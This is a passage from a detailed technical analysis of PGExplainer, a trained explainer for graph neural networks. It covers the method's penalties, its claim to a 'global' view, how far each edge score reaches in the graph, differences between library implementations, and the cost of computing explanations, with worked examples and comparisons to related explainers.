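The temperature falls from 5 to 2 during training, following $\tau^{(t)} = \tau_0(\tau_T/\tau_0)^t$, where $\tau_0$ is 5 and $\tau_T$ is 2. Here t has to be the fraction of training completed, which makes the temperature 3.2 at the halfway point. If t were the epoch number, the temperature would already be 2 after the first epoch and practically zero by the last.

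PGExplainer uses GNNExplainer's size and entropy penalties, with coefficients of 0.05 and 1.0 respectively. Luo and colleagues' formula applies the size penalty to the absolute values of the scores. This would pull an edge's score of −3 towards 0, which raises the edge's probability from 0.05 towards 0.5 and makes the explanation larger. They probably meant to penalise the weights instead, since they also describe the term as penalising all edge weights.

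The experiments varied both penalty coefficients from 0 to 5 on the synthetic datasets. Without any penalties, PGExplainer remained competitive on all of them except BA-Community, where the entropy penalty was important. On BA-Shapes, the coefficients hardly mattered, and the plotted AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97.

Luo and colleagues also propose two optional penalties. The budget penalty is for users who want at most B edges:

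$$R_b = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{(i,j)} \hat e_{ij} - B\Big).$$

If B is 5 and the sampled weights add up to 7.2, the penalty is 2.2. It is zero if they add up to 5 or less, so unlike the ordinary size penalty, it doesn't keep shrinking an explanation that is already small enough.

The connectivity penalty applies to pairs of edges that meet at a node. If the two edges have the sampled weights a and b, the penalty is

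$$-a\log b \;-\; (1-a)\log(1-b).$$

The penalty is 0.33 when two adjacent edges both have weight 0.9, but 2.08 when their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. It is also 0.33 when both weights are 0.1, so it does not favour keeping both edges over dropping both. The penalty discourages boundaries between kept and dropped edges, which tends to produce connected explanations but does not guarantee them. It also penalises a correct motif where it joins the rest of the graph.

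Luo and colleagues left both penalties out of the main experiments to make the comparison with GNNExplainer fair. They tested the connectivity penalty separately on a version of BA-Shapes with extra random edges, and showed the explanation of a single instance at three penalty strengths. The journal version calculates the penalty from the edge probabilities instead of the sampled weights and adds a count of connected pieces. In one case, the penalty modestly reduced the average number of pieces, from 1.62 to 1.50.

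### Is the view global?

Luo and colleagues say that PGExplainer explains each instance "with a global view of the GNN model", and they credit this view for its advantage over GNNExplainer. The network shares its weights across instances, and what it learns from some instances does carry over to new ones. When Luo and colleagues trained it on between 1 and 30 instances and tested it on others, training on more instances raised the AUC and made it vary less between runs.

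The reviewers of Luo and colleagues' paper nevertheless objected to the word "global". In interpretability research, a global explanation describes a model's behaviour in general, while a local one accounts for a single prediction. PGExplainer's output is a ranking of the edges in one graph. One reviewer argued that this is a local explanation even if one shared network produces all the rankings, unless that network is simple enough for people to interpret. The same reviewer noted that somebody would still have to compare many explanations to conclude that "mutagens contain the NO<sub>2</sub> group". Another reviewer preferred the term "model-level explanation". The official meta-review included a request that Luo and colleagues "avoid the characterization of their work as 'global explanations'".

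The published paper kept its claim of a global view, and the journal version by Luo and colleagues goes further, calling the method "naturally applicable to provide global explanations of GNNs". But the case study in the journal version supports the reviewers. The GNN in this study classified 460 people by their brain networks, and the researchers wanted to know which brain regions mattered across a whole group, so they averaged the explanations of the people in that group. This averaging is not part of PGExplainer and could also be done with GNNExplainer's masks.

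A separate problem from the reviewers' objection is that each edge's score uses limited information about the graph. The weights Ψ reflect the whole training set, but when the network scores an edge, it receives only two or three embeddings from the graph being explained. It does not receive the readout vector, the predicted label or the scores of other edges.

### Other trained explainers

The best evidence for sharing weights comes from GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov developed at the same time as PGExplainer and described in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). They were concerned about what they call hindsight bias, in which a search run on a single prediction can find a small subgraph that gives the right output but is not what the GNN relied on. GraphMask decides separately for each layer whether to keep an edge's message,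 and replaces dropped messages with a learned baseline instead of zero. It uses a variant of the concrete distribution that can produce exact zeros.

They tested this with a model that predicts whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another. A single edge of the winning colour is enough to reproduce the answer, although the model relies on all edges of both colours. GNNExplainer found only 17% of the relevant edges. GraphMask found 26% when it optimised each graph separately and 100% with a shared network. Comparing the two GraphMask results isolates the effect of sharing better than comparing PGExplainer with GNNExplainer, which differ in other ways too.

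Later methods changed other parts of the design. *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces ReFine, which trains a separate explainer for each label because Wang and colleagues consider one shared network too limited to tell the patterns of different classes apart. Each explainer computes its own embeddings. ReFine then fine-tunes the result for the individual graph, which brings back some of the computation that a separate search needs. *PAGE* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and reconstructs it, then keeps only the compressed features that help to predict the GNN's output and turns them into an edge mask. The decoder they describe still calculates each edge's weight from the vectors of its two endpoints, which come from an encoder with only two message-passing layers,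 although Qiu and colleagues present the method as working on whole graphs instead of individual edges.

Some GNNs use PGExplainer's scoring formula to produce explanations as part of their predictions. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes the formula as a common choice for such models. In the journal version of their paper, Luo and colleagues turn PGExplainer into a model of this kind. They first train a GNN normally, then train it together with the explainer to predict the true label from both the complete graph and the sampled explanations. On five graph-classification datasets, adding an explainer with a size penalty improved accuracy by up to 17.8%. They also replaced the small scoring network with a linear model, a deeper network and a GNN. The GNN scorer could pass information between edges before scoring them, but it did not improve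 the explanations. Luo and colleagues suggest that the embeddings already contain enough information about the graph's structure.

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) used the design to explain why a GNN flags particular interactions in a messaging network as suspicious. The explainer network scores an edge from the embeddings of its two endpoints, the embeddings of the flagged interaction's two endpoints, and the time the edge occurred. It uses binary concrete sampling with a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.5.

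Their results show that consistent explanations aren't necessarily accurate. For this detector, sharing one network made explanations more stable but less faithful than searching separately for each prediction. When they trained the network only to preserve the prediction, as PGExplainer does, its rankings barely changed under small changes to the input, with an average correlation of 0.86. But it scored 0.21 on a combined measure of how sufficient and how necessary the selected edges were, against 0.20 for random selection. Training the network to also make the prediction fail without the selected edges raised this score to 0.29. The separate searches reached 0.38, although their rankings were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.54.

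PGExplainer's sampling and loss do not require node embeddings as inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to find which connections inside a transformer, the type of network behind language models, produce a given behaviour. The adapted explainer network uses the transformer's parameters to score each connection. It reached a median AUC of 0.95 in 16 test cases with known answers.

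## Why does each edge's score depend only on a neighbourhood of the edge?

PGExplainer calculates an edge's score from node embeddings, so the score can depend only on the parts of the graph that affect those embeddings.

### What an embedding depends on

On the path of five nodes, two layers carried a feature at most two hops. A proof by induction extends this to any graph and any number of layers, and it covers edges as well as features. The claim is that node i's vector after layer l, $h_i^l$, depends on nothing except

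- the features of nodes at distance l or less from i, and
- the edges with at least one endpoint at distance l − 1 or less from i.

For l = 0, the vector is node i's row of the feature matrix. It depends on one node's features and on no edges, so the claim holds.

Now suppose the claim holds after layer l − 1. In the scheme that Luo and colleagues use, layer l computes $h_i^l$ from node i's previous vector, the previous vectors of its neighbours, and the list of neighbours itself. A neighbour j is one hop from i. Its previous vector depends on features at most l − 1 hops from j, which are at most l hops from i. It also depends on edges with an endpoint at most l − 2 hops from j, and that endpoint is at most l − 1 hops from i. The list of neighbours depends only on the edges at i, which have an endpoint at distance 0. The claim therefore holds for layer l, and by induction for every layer,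 including the last. So the embedding $z_i$ depends only on the L-hop neighbourhood of i.

This is an upper limit, and a trained GNN may ignore much of the neighbourhood.

The second part of the claim also rules out some edges inside the neighbourhood. If both endpoints of an edge are at distance L from node i, neither is at distance L − 1 or less, so the edge cannot affect $z_i$. The smallest example is a triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 with a one-layer GNN. If the layer adds up the features of a node and its neighbours, node 1's embedding is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with or without the edge between nodes 2 and 3. With two layers the edge matters, because the embedding is $3x_1 + 3x_2 + 3x_3$ with it and $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$ without it.

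### From two embeddings to one score

For graph classification, the score of an edge depends on the embeddings of both endpoints. Consider a path of eight nodes and a GNN with two of the same summing layers. The embeddings of nodes 4 and 5 are

$$z_4 = x_2 + 2x_3 + 3x_4 + 2x_5 + x_6, \qquad z_5 = x_3 + 2x_4 + 3x_5 + 2x_6 + x_7.$$

The score of the edge between nodes 4 and 5 can therefore depend on nodes 2 to 7, but not on node 1 or node 8. Node 7 is two hops from node 5 and three from node 4.

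In general, an edge's score depends on the L-hop neighbourhoods of its two endpoints, where L is the number of GNN layers. Every node in these neighbourhoods is within L hops of one endpoint and within L + 1 hops of the other. For the three-layer GNNs that Luo and colleagues explain, a score can therefore depend on nodes up to four hops from an endpoint. The share of the graph this covers varies greatly between datasets.

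The scoring network does not extend this range, because its only inputs are the two embeddings and its weights Ψ are constant by the time it explains a new graph. The order of the embeddings can change the score, since [$z_4$; $z_5$] and [$z_5$; $z_4$] are different inputs. DGL (Deep Graph Library) and DIG (Dive into Graphs), two programming libraries with their own versions of PGExplainer, average the edge weights for the two directions. Both directions use the same two embeddings, so the average depends on the same part of the graph.

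### The definition of a local explanation

Huang and colleagues turned this limitation into a formal property. They call an explanation function r-local if it meets two conditions:

1. Whether a node v is in the explanation depends on the input graph G only through v's r-hop neighbourhood, $G_{v,r}$.
2. An edge of G is in the explanation if and only if both of its endpoints are.

The first condition is the Markov chain $\mathbb{1}(v \in V') \leftrightarrow G_{v,r} \leftrightarrow G$, where V′ is the set of nodes in the explanation. This means that once $G_{v,r}$ is known, the rest of the graph provides no further information about whether v is included. The condition allows randomness, so it can apply to subgraphs sampled with PGExplainer's edge probabilities.

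Huang and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that any explanation PGExplainer produces for a GNN with L layers is L-local. They call this straightforward because the computation graphs are bounded, and they do not give a detailed proof.

The definitions imply a radius of L + 1 instead. PGExplainer selects edges, so a node v enters the explanation when at least one of its edges does. The score of the edge between v and a neighbour u depends on $z_u$, which can depend on nodes L hops from u, and those nodes may be L + 1 hops from v.

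The path of eight nodes is a counterexample to the smaller radius. Suppose that the scoring network computes $z_i + z_j - 0.5$ and that the explanation keeps every edge with a positive score. If all features are 0, every edge has a score of −0.5 and the explanation is empty. Changing the feature of node 7 to 1 raises $z_5$ to 1 but leaves $z_3$ and $z_4$ at 0, so the edge between nodes 4 and 5 has a score of 0.5, and node 4 enters the explanation. Yet node 4's 2-hop neighbourhood, nodes 2 to 6, is the same in both cases. If edges are drawn at random instead, the change to node 7 still affects node 4, raising the probability that it has at least one selected edge from 0.61 to 0.76.

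The second condition does not quite fit PGExplainer either. If PGExplainer keeps two edges of a triangle, the explanation contains all three nodes but not the third edge. Huang and colleagues describe the condition as requiring that the explanation be a subgraph of G. That is weaker than the condition they wrote, and PGExplainer meets it.

Neither correction changes the main point. The proposition holds for edges in the sense that nothing more than L hops from an edge's nearer endpoint can affect its score. Huang and colleagues also allow any radius r in their result on what an explanation loses by being local. Applying that result to PGExplainer requires assuming that the motifs are one hop further apart.

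### Node classification: L hops or 2L?

When PGExplainer explains the prediction for a node v, the graph that the GNN processes to produce the embeddings determines how far from v a node or edge can be and still affect the scores. Luo and colleagues run the GNN on v's extracted L-hop neighbourhood, but an implementation could run it on the full graph and pick out the embeddings it needs.

On the original path of five nodes, with two layers and node 1 as the target, the two procedures give these embeddings for nodes 1, 2 and 3:

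| Node | Hops from target | Embedding on the full path | Embedding on the subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,232 | 232 |
| 3 | 2 | 12,321 | 221 |

By the induction above, if a node is d hops from the target and d + l is at most L, extraction doesn't change the node's vector after layer l. The final embeddings are the vectors after layer L, so only the target's embedding is certain to stay the same.

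On the subgraph, each score can depend only on what is within L hops of the target, because the GNN receives nothing else. On the full graph, an endpoint L hops from the target has an embedding that can depend on nodes another L hops away, so the scores can depend on nodes up to 2L hops from the target. In the example, node 5 is four hops from node 1. If its feature changes from 10,000 to 0, the full-graph embedding of node 3 falls from 12,321 to 2,321, and the score of the edge between nodes 2 and 3 can change with it, even though the GNN's prediction for node 1 stays the same.

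This is an argument for extraction, since an explanation should not change because of something that cannot affect the prediction. But running the GNN on the full graph also has an advantage, because each node then has a single embedding and one run is enough for all targets. The GNN's prediction for node 1 uses neither version of node 3's embedding, only node 3's original feature.

Libraries differ on this point, and DGL follows the published algorithm. For each target, it extracts a subgraph, runs the GNN on it, and joins the embeddings of the edge's two endpoints and the target. An edge's score therefore depends only on the graph within L hops of the target. The user must supply the number of hops, which has to match the number of message-passing layers, according to DGL's documentation.

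In the documentation's example, each edge's score depends on a smaller neighbourhood. The GNN has two layers and the number of hops is set to 2, but the model gives the explainer the first layer's vectors as embeddings. The target's vector therefore doesn't include the features of nodes two hops away, although the prediction depends on them.

DIG mixes the two procedures. It runs the GNN on the full graph when training the scoring network for node classification, but on the extracted subgraph when explaining a prediction. In the example above, the scoring network would be trained with an embedding of 12,321 for node 3 and later receive 221 for the same node. So the scores can depend on information up to 2L hops away in training but only up to L hops away afterwards, and the network has to explain predictions using embeddings unlike those it was trained on.

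PyTorch Geometric appears to use the full graph throughout. The user passes PGExplainer the whole graph and the index of the target node. A helper function shared by PyTorch Geometric's explainers can then set the weights of all edges outside the target's L-hop neighbourhood to zero. This removes distant edges from the explanation, but not distant information from the scores of the remaining edges. If the embeddings come from the full graph, as this design suggests, those scores can depend on nodes up to 2L hops from the target.

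The helper finds L by counting the message-passing layers in the model, at one hop each. This can underestimate the reach of a GNN, because some layers pass messages several times internally. The helper would then give a weight of zero to edges that affect the prediction.

Both DGL and DIG keep every edge between two extracted nodes, including edges that join two nodes at distance L from the target. Edges between nodes at distance L cannot affect the target's prediction, by the message-passing argument, but they still receive scores. The prediction therefore provides no direct training signal for them, and their scores depend on the penalties and on what the network has learned from other edges.

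Extracting a subgraph can also impose a tighter limit than the number of layers does. The detector that Nekka and colleagues explain receives only a subgraph around the interaction it evaluates. In their experiments, this subgraph extends one hop from the interaction's two endpoints, with at most 20 nodes per hop. Their explainer's scores cannot depend on anything outside it, however many layers the detector has.

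### Why GNNExplainer's weights can depend on distant edges

In graph classification, GNNExplainer's edge weights are not local, because the search adjusts each weight to reduce a loss that depends on the readout, which combines information from the entire graph.

Suppose a large molecule can contain two influential edges, a and b, at opposite ends. The GNN's evidence for "mutagenic" starts at −4, each edge adds 8 times its weight, and a sigmoid turns the total into a probability P. Edge a currently has a weight of 0.5.

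If the molecule does not contain b, the total is 0 and P is 0.5. Raising a's weight slightly then reduces −log P at a rate of 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4, far more than the size penalty of 0.005 per unit of weight. If the molecule contains b at full weight, the total is 8, P is 0.9997 and the rate is only 0.0027, less than the size penalty. The entropy penalty has no slope at a weight of 0.5, so GNNExplainer's next step raises a's weight in the molecule without b and lowers it in the molecule with b.

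If two molecules differ only in b, and b is too far from edge a to affect the embeddings of a's endpoints, PGExplainer must give a the same score in both. This is because it calculates the score with a shared network that receives only local inputs. Masking is not the cause, since both methods use masks.

During training, PGExplainer passes weighted graphs through the readout, so distant edges affect the gradients. But these gradients can only change Ψ, the explainer network's parameters. If the gradients from one training molecule push the score of edge a up and those from the other push it down, the network still gives edge a the same score in both.

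DGL's version lacks even this indirect influence. The code discards the gradient of the output probabilities for the weighted graph before it computes the loss, so although the loss includes the prediction term, only the size and entropy penalties can change Ψ. A user who tests PGExplainer with this code would therefore learn little about how well local scores can explain a prediction.

For node classification, the difference between the two methods is much smaller. GNNExplainer's loss then depends on the GNN only through $z_v$, so its edge weights depend only on v's L-hop neighbourhood. PGExplainer's edge weights can depend on nodes further from v if it uses full-graph embeddings.

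### Layers and features that extend the reach

The induction assumes that the input features describe individual nodes and that each layer updates a node using only its own vector and those of its neighbours. Several common GNN components break one of these assumptions.

**Symmetric degree normalisation** adds one hop to the neighbourhood, regardless of the number of layers. The graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most widely used GNNs, divides the message from node j to node i by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of neighbours of the two nodes, usually plus one for the node itself. Computing $d_j$ requires counting edges that do not touch node i. After L layers, an embedding depends on the degrees of nodes at distance L, and these degrees count edges to nodes at distance L + 1. The features of the nodes at distance L + 1 still have no effect.

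With two such layers on the path of five nodes, and no learned weights or non-linear functions, node 3's feature contributes to node 1's embedding with a factor of $1/(d_2\sqrt{d_1 d_3})$, which is 0.136. Removing the edge between nodes 3 and 4 lowers $d_3$ from 3 to 2 and raises the factor to 0.167, but changing node 4's feature leaves node 1's embedding unchanged.

This also affects subgraph extraction. Cutting the path after node 3 has the same effect as removing that edge, so even the target's embedding changes. DGL's examples use a layer that applies symmetric normalisation by default. In node classification, the code takes the prediction on the extracted subgraph as the one to preserve, and this can differ from the GNN's prediction on the full graph. Extracting L + 1 hops instead of L would give every relevant node its correct degree.

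Normalising by the receiving node's own degree does not enlarge the neighbourhood, which already includes the edges at node i. Nekka and colleagues' detector normalises this way, so when an explainer lowers an edge's weight, it could also lower the degree by which the layer divides. Nekka and colleagues avoid this by computing degrees on the unmasked graph. They explain that a mask of all ones therefore reproduces the detector's output exactly. In their test, the two sets of scores differed by at most about 0.0000001, the limit of the computer's precision.

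That reason is incomplete, because with a mask of all ones, recalculated degrees would equal the original degrees. Keeping the original degrees helps with every other mask. For example, if a node has the value 0 and its three neighbours have the values 12, 0 and 0, the layer divides the sum by 4 to get 3. Dropping the edge to a neighbour with the value 0 should leave this result unchanged, and it does if the layer keeps the original degree. With a recalculated degree, the layer would divide 12 by 3 and get 4. An edge that carries no information would then appear to matter, because removing it strengthens the other messages.

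**Batch normalisation** can remove the limit. In training mode, it subtracts the mean over all nodes in the current batch and divides by their standard deviation, so every node's vector depends on every other node in the batch. After one summing layer on the path of five nodes, node 1 has the value 11 and the mean is 4,666.4. If node 5's feature drops from 10,000 to 0, the mean falls to 666.4, and node 1's value after subtraction changes from −4,655.4 to −655.4. If the batch contains several graphs, a node's vector depends on the nodes of the other graphs too.

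In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and standard deviation, which are constants, so the original limit applies again. PyTorch Geometric's function for obtaining embeddings switches the model to evaluation mode and then restores the previous mode. DGL's PGExplainer never makes this switch, so users have to make it themselves. With layer normalisation, the limit still applies if each node's vector is rescaled separately, but averaging over the whole graph has the same effect as batch normalisation in training mode.

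Virtual nodes and global attention create shortcuts between distant nodes. A virtual node is an extra node with an edge to every real one. It collects information from all nodes in the first layer and can return it in the second, so any node can influence any other after two layers. The induction still holds for the enlarged graph, but all nodes in it are within two hops of each other. With global attention, each node combines information from all other nodes directly, so one layer is enough.

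**Spectral position features** break the assumption about the inputs. They are computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the whole graph, and they indicate roughly where each node lies. For a path of five nodes, the first non-constant eigenvector of the graph Laplacian (the matrix of degrees minus the adjacency matrix) has a value of 0.60 at node 1, with the sign chosen to make this value positive. Adding a sixth node at the far end changes the value to 0.56, so node 1's input feature changes before the GNN passes any messages.

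Huang and colleagues' definition does not account for this change of reach. Their $G_{v,r}$ includes the features of the nodes in the neighbourhood, so a score that depends only on those features still counts as local, even if the features summarise the whole graph. An explainer for such a GNN can therefore be r-local under the definition and still respond to changes outside the neighbourhood.

### Local scores and a global cut-off

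The explanation a user sees may not be local, even if every score is. Luo and colleagues keep the top K edges, with K set to the number of motif edges for the synthetic datasets and to 10 for MUTAG. An example for whole-graph predictions in PyTorch Geometric's *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* also keeps the top 10 edges. Whether an edge is among the top K depends on the scores of all other edges, however far away.

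Suppose K is 2, and the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a molecule's only nitro group have the highest scores, 3.0 and 2.9, so they form the explanation. A second molecule has the same group and another nitro group too far away to affect those scores, whose bonds score 3.2 and 3.1. The first group's scores are unchanged, but the explanation now contains only the second group's bonds. Selecting the top K edges is not r-local for any fixed radius r, because the second group could be arbitrarily far away. Therefore, even with the radius corrected to L + 1, Proposition 1 applies to randomly drawn subgraphs and to fixed cut-offs, but not to the top K edges.

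PGExplainer compares edges across the graph only after scoring them, and it uses only the order of their scores. With K = 3, the explanation for the second molecule would contain one complete group and one bond from the other.

Local scores also make ties likely. If two nitro groups have identical surroundings within the neighbourhood that the scores depend on, their corresponding bonds receive identical scores, apart from rounding errors. The explanation then depends on how the program breaks ties. DIG's evaluation keeps only edges whose weights are strictly above a threshold, while its plots also keep edges whose weights equal the threshold. If four bonds share the highest weight and K is 2, the evaluation selects none of them and the plot shows all four.

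A fixed cut-off, such as a probability of 0.5, keeps the selection local and selects either all or none of the edges with the same score. The size of the explanation then varies from graph to graph, and it can be very large for a graph with many similar motifs.

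## How large is the computation graph, and what does it cost to explain?

An edge's score can depend only on the part of the graph within a certain distance, which can contain anywhere from a handful of nodes to most of the graph. The number of nodes determines how restrictive this limit is in practice and how much work an explainer has to do. That number also depends on which of three objects the term "computation graph" refers to.

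### Three objects with one name

The L-hop subgraph contains every node within L hops of the target node and the edges between them. Luo and colleagues call it the local computation graph.

The layered graph has one copy of a node for each layer in which that node's vector can affect the output. This is what He and colleagues call the "computation graph". The last layer contains only the target, the layer before it contains the target and its neighbours, and layer 0 contains every node within L hops of the target. Each connection carries one message from a copy in one layer to a copy in the next. If the GNN also uses a node's own previous vector, a connection joins the node's successive copies. All connections lead towards the output, so the layered graph has no cycles even if the input graph does.

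The tree of all walks has a separate branch for each route a feature can take to the target. A route may cross the same edge several times or stay at a node for a layer.

For the five-node path with two summing layers and node 3 as the target, the L-hop subgraph is the whole path. The layered graph has nine nodes: one copy in layer 2, three in layer 1 and five in layer 0. The tree has nine complete walks, which equals the sum of the digits in node 3's embedding, 12,321. The table gives the number of nodes in each object for this case and three larger ones.

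| Input graph | Layers | L-hop subgraph | Layered graph | Tree of walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| path of five nodes, target in the middle | 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| tree, 3 neighbours per node | 3 | 22 | 37 | 85 |
| tree, 10 neighbours per node | 3 | 911 | 1,024 | 1,464 |
| 11 nodes, all joined to each other | 3 | 11 | 34 | 1,464 |

The last two rows have the same number of walks because every node has ten neighbours in both. With five layers, the 11-node graph would still have an L-hop subgraph of 11 nodes, and its layered graph would have only 56 nodes, but there would be 161,051 complete walks. The layered graph is at most L + 1 times as large as the subgraph, while the number of walks grows exponentially with L.

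A GNN computes each node's vector once per layer and reuses it rather than following each walk separately, so the layered graph is a better guide to how much it computes than the number of walks. Programs usually compute more than this because they update every node of the subgraph in every layer. In the tree with ten neighbours per node, they make 2,733 updates, although the target's prediction needs only 113 of them. PGExplainer needs the rest too because it scores edges from the final embeddings of all these nodes.

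### How fast a neighbourhood grows

Suppose every node has d neighbours. The target then has d nodes at one hop. Each of those has d − 1 neighbours besides the target, so there are at most d(d − 1) nodes at two hops, and at most $d(d-1)^{k-1}$ at k hops. For d > 2, the largest possible L-hop neighbourhood has

$$1 + d\sum_{k=1}^{L}(d-1)^{k-1} = 1 + d\,\frac{(d-1)^L - 1}{d-2}$$

nodes. With three layers, this is 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 22 for d = 3, and 1 + 10 + 90 + 810 = 911 for d = 10. A neighbourhood reaches this size only if no two routes lead to the same node, which makes it a tree.

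*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) measured the actual sizes of the computation graphs in three of the synthetic datasets. The paper tests, on three-layer GNNs, a method that searches for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes a node's prediction.

| Dataset | Nodes in the graph | Average nodes within three hops | Share of the graph | Average edges | Edges in the motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
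| Tree-Cycles | 871 | 19.12 | 2.2% | 18.99 | 6 |
| Tree-Grid | 1,231 | 30.69 | 2.5% | 33.94 | 12 |
| BA-Shapes | 700 | 304.40 | 43% | 1,106.24 | 6 |

In BA-Shapes, an average node's prediction can depend on almost half of the graph. The motif is also harder to find there than in Tree-Cycles, because it makes up only about one in 180 of the edges in an average computation graph. In Tree-Cycles, it makes up about a third of the 19 edges in an average computation graph, and a program could test all of the roughly 500,000 subsets of those edges.

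The average number of neighbours is a poor guide to these sizes. It is 2.2 in Tree-Cycles, 2.8 in Tree-Grid and 5.9 in BA-Shapes, for which the formula gives 9, 17 and 174 nodes. The measured average sizes are roughly twice as large. The formula is meant to give a maximum, but the sizes can exceed it because it assumes that all nodes have the same number of neighbours. In a star of one hub and 100 other nodes, for example, the average is about two neighbours, so the formula gives five nodes within two hops, but all 101 nodes are within two hops of each other.

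Hubs enlarge computation graphs in BA-Shapes too, because most nodes in a Barabási–Albert graph are only a hop or two from a hub. Once a neighbourhood includes a hub, the next hop adds all the hub's neighbours.

The same growth is a practical problem for companies with very large graphs. *AGL* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2020) describes a system that the payments company Ant Financial built for graphs with billions of nodes. It stores a separate k-hop neighbourhood for each training node, so that many machines can work independently. The largest graph in the paper has 6.23 billion nodes and 338 billion edges, or about 54 edges per node. If every node had exactly 54 incoming edges, a two-layer GNN would need up to 2,971 nodes for one prediction. Hubs would make some neighbourhoods far larger, so the system samples neighbours to limit their size. An explainer would have to use the same sample as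 the prediction it explains, because edges outside that sample had no effect on the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also state that the k-hop neighbourhood contains the "sufficient and necessary information" for a k-layer GNN. It is sufficient, but their definition includes edges between two nodes at distance k, which are not necessary.

### What an explanation costs

According to Luo and colleagues, PGExplainer explains a new instance with |E| edges in O(|E|) time and GNNExplainer in O(T|E|) time, where T is the number of optimisation steps. In node classification, |E| is the number of edges in the extracted subgraph, so both methods process nearly 60 times as many edges for an average BA-Shapes node as for an average Tree-Cycles node.

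The reported speed-up of up to 108 times excludes PGExplainer's training time but includes GNNExplainer's complete search. Luo and colleagues justify the exclusion by showing that PGExplainer performs relatively well with few training instances. That is a reasonable argument for someone who trains on a few instances and then explains thousands. With 30 training instances, 30 epochs and one sampled graph per instance, training takes 900 runs of the GNN with gradients, as many as GNNExplainer uses for nine explanations of 100 steps each.

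PGExplainer's advantage is much smaller when it is trained on every prediction to be explained. It then needs 30 runs with gradients per prediction if it samples one graph at a time, compared with 100 to 300 for GNNExplainer. By this count PGExplainer is 3 to 10 times faster, and drawing more samples would reduce its advantage further.

*SliceGX* includes training time in its comparison of seven explainers, which used 100 test nodes from each of six datasets. Only PGExplainer, GraphMask and SliceGX finished within 24 hours on Amazon, the largest dataset; GNNExplainer did not. PGExplainer is therefore still fast when training time is included, but its explanations for Amazon were poor. Removing the selected subgraph lowered the probability of the predicted label by only 0.04 on average, while keeping only that subgraph lowered it by 0.85.

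### Explaining many nodes in parallel

A GNN can predict the labels of all nodes in one run, but GNNExplainer usually explains them one at a time. In *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) call the obstacle to explaining them together gradient mixing. If two target nodes share a neighbour, a single backward pass adds up that neighbour's gradients from both predictions, so the explainer can't separate them.

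Their solution is to divide the graph into clusters and explain one node from each cluster at the same time. They proceed as follows:

1. Partition the nodes with METIS, an algorithm that cuts as few edges as it can.
2. Add copies of the missing nodes and edges around each cluster, out to as many hops as the GNN has layers.
3. Choose one original node per cluster, explain all the chosen nodes in one batch, and repeat until no nodes are left.

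The copies give every original node its complete computation graph, and the clusters share no nodes, so gradients cannot mix. The overlap is very large, however. These are the results for GNNExplainer on Cora, a citation network, with a two-layer GNN:

| Clusters | Time (seconds) | Additional nodes | Average cluster with copies, as a share of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,069 | 0% | 100% |
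| 8 | 574 | 399% | 62% |
| 32 | 251 | 1,085% | 37% |
| 128 | 128 | 2,775% | 22% |

With 128 clusters, each contains less than 1% of the original nodes, but adding everything within two hops brings it to 22%.

Llorente and colleagues estimate that using c clusters reduces computation by a factor of c/(1 + r/m), where m is the number of original edges and r the number of copied ones. For 128 clusters this gives 4.3, but the measured speed-up was 24. They attribute such differences to the slow Python loop that starts each sequential run, which suggests that much of the speed-up comes from avoiding this overhead. The estimate also assumes that each sequential explanation processes the whole graph. Extracting the target's L-hop subgraph first, as Luo and colleagues do, would make a stronger baseline.

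In the paper's own table, GNNExplainer's explanations differ from those of sequential runs, although the paper describes the explanations as exactly the same. With eight clusters and all the copies in place, 72% of explanations contained at least one node whose importance differed from the sequential result by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 0.07% contained a difference above 0.7. GNNExplainer's random starting values are a likely cause, since the copies preserve the predictions.

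Leaving out the copies saves memory but badly distorts the explanations. With 128 clusters and no copies, the time fell to 25 seconds, and 71% of explanations had a node that differed by more than 0.7.

Llorente and colleagues say that PGExplainer has a similar problem and would need its own solution. The problem affects training, where each target needs its own weighted graph. Once trained, PGExplainer computes no gradients, so its scoring network can process any number of edge–target pairs together if it uses full-graph embeddings.

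### One weight for several layers

PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both give each input edge a single weight for all layers. In the layered graph, an edge can appear up to L times, and the copies can have very different effects. On the path with two layers and node 1 as the target, the edge between nodes 2 and 3 matters only in the first layer, when node 3's feature moves to node 2, because only messages to node 1 can affect the prediction in the second layer. In general, an edge whose nearer endpoint is k hops from the target can matter only in the first L − k layers.

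Even where an edge matters in both layers, one weight can obscure its effects. With node 3 as the target, let the edge between nodes 2 and 3 have a weight of $w_1$ in the first layer and $w_2$ in the second. Node 3's embedding is then

$$12{,}200 + 10w_1 + 11w_2 + 100w_1w_2.$$

Removing the edge from the first layer alone lowers the embedding by 110, and from the second layer alone by 111. Removing it from both lowers the embedding by only 121, because node 3's own feature crosses the edge twice.

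Separate weights also make the gradient easier to interpret. At full weight, the gradient for $w_2$ is 111, which is exactly the effect of removing the edge from that layer. If both layers share one weight, the gradient is 221, although removing the edge changes the embedding by 121. He and colleagues prove that layerwise gradients equal the effects of layerwise removal for every linear GNN. One backward pass then gives the effect of each edge in each layer, whereas testing the removals separately would take up to L|E| runs. The proof does not cover non-linear layers, but the two measures remained very similar in all four layers of their Infection model.

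Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask, which masks each layer separately, to a three-layer GNN that answers questions by combining evidence from several documents. Each node is a mention of an entity, such as a person or place. Three kinds of edge connect mentions that have matching text, occur in the same document or refer to the same entity. A fourth kind, called "complement", connects every pair with no other edge.

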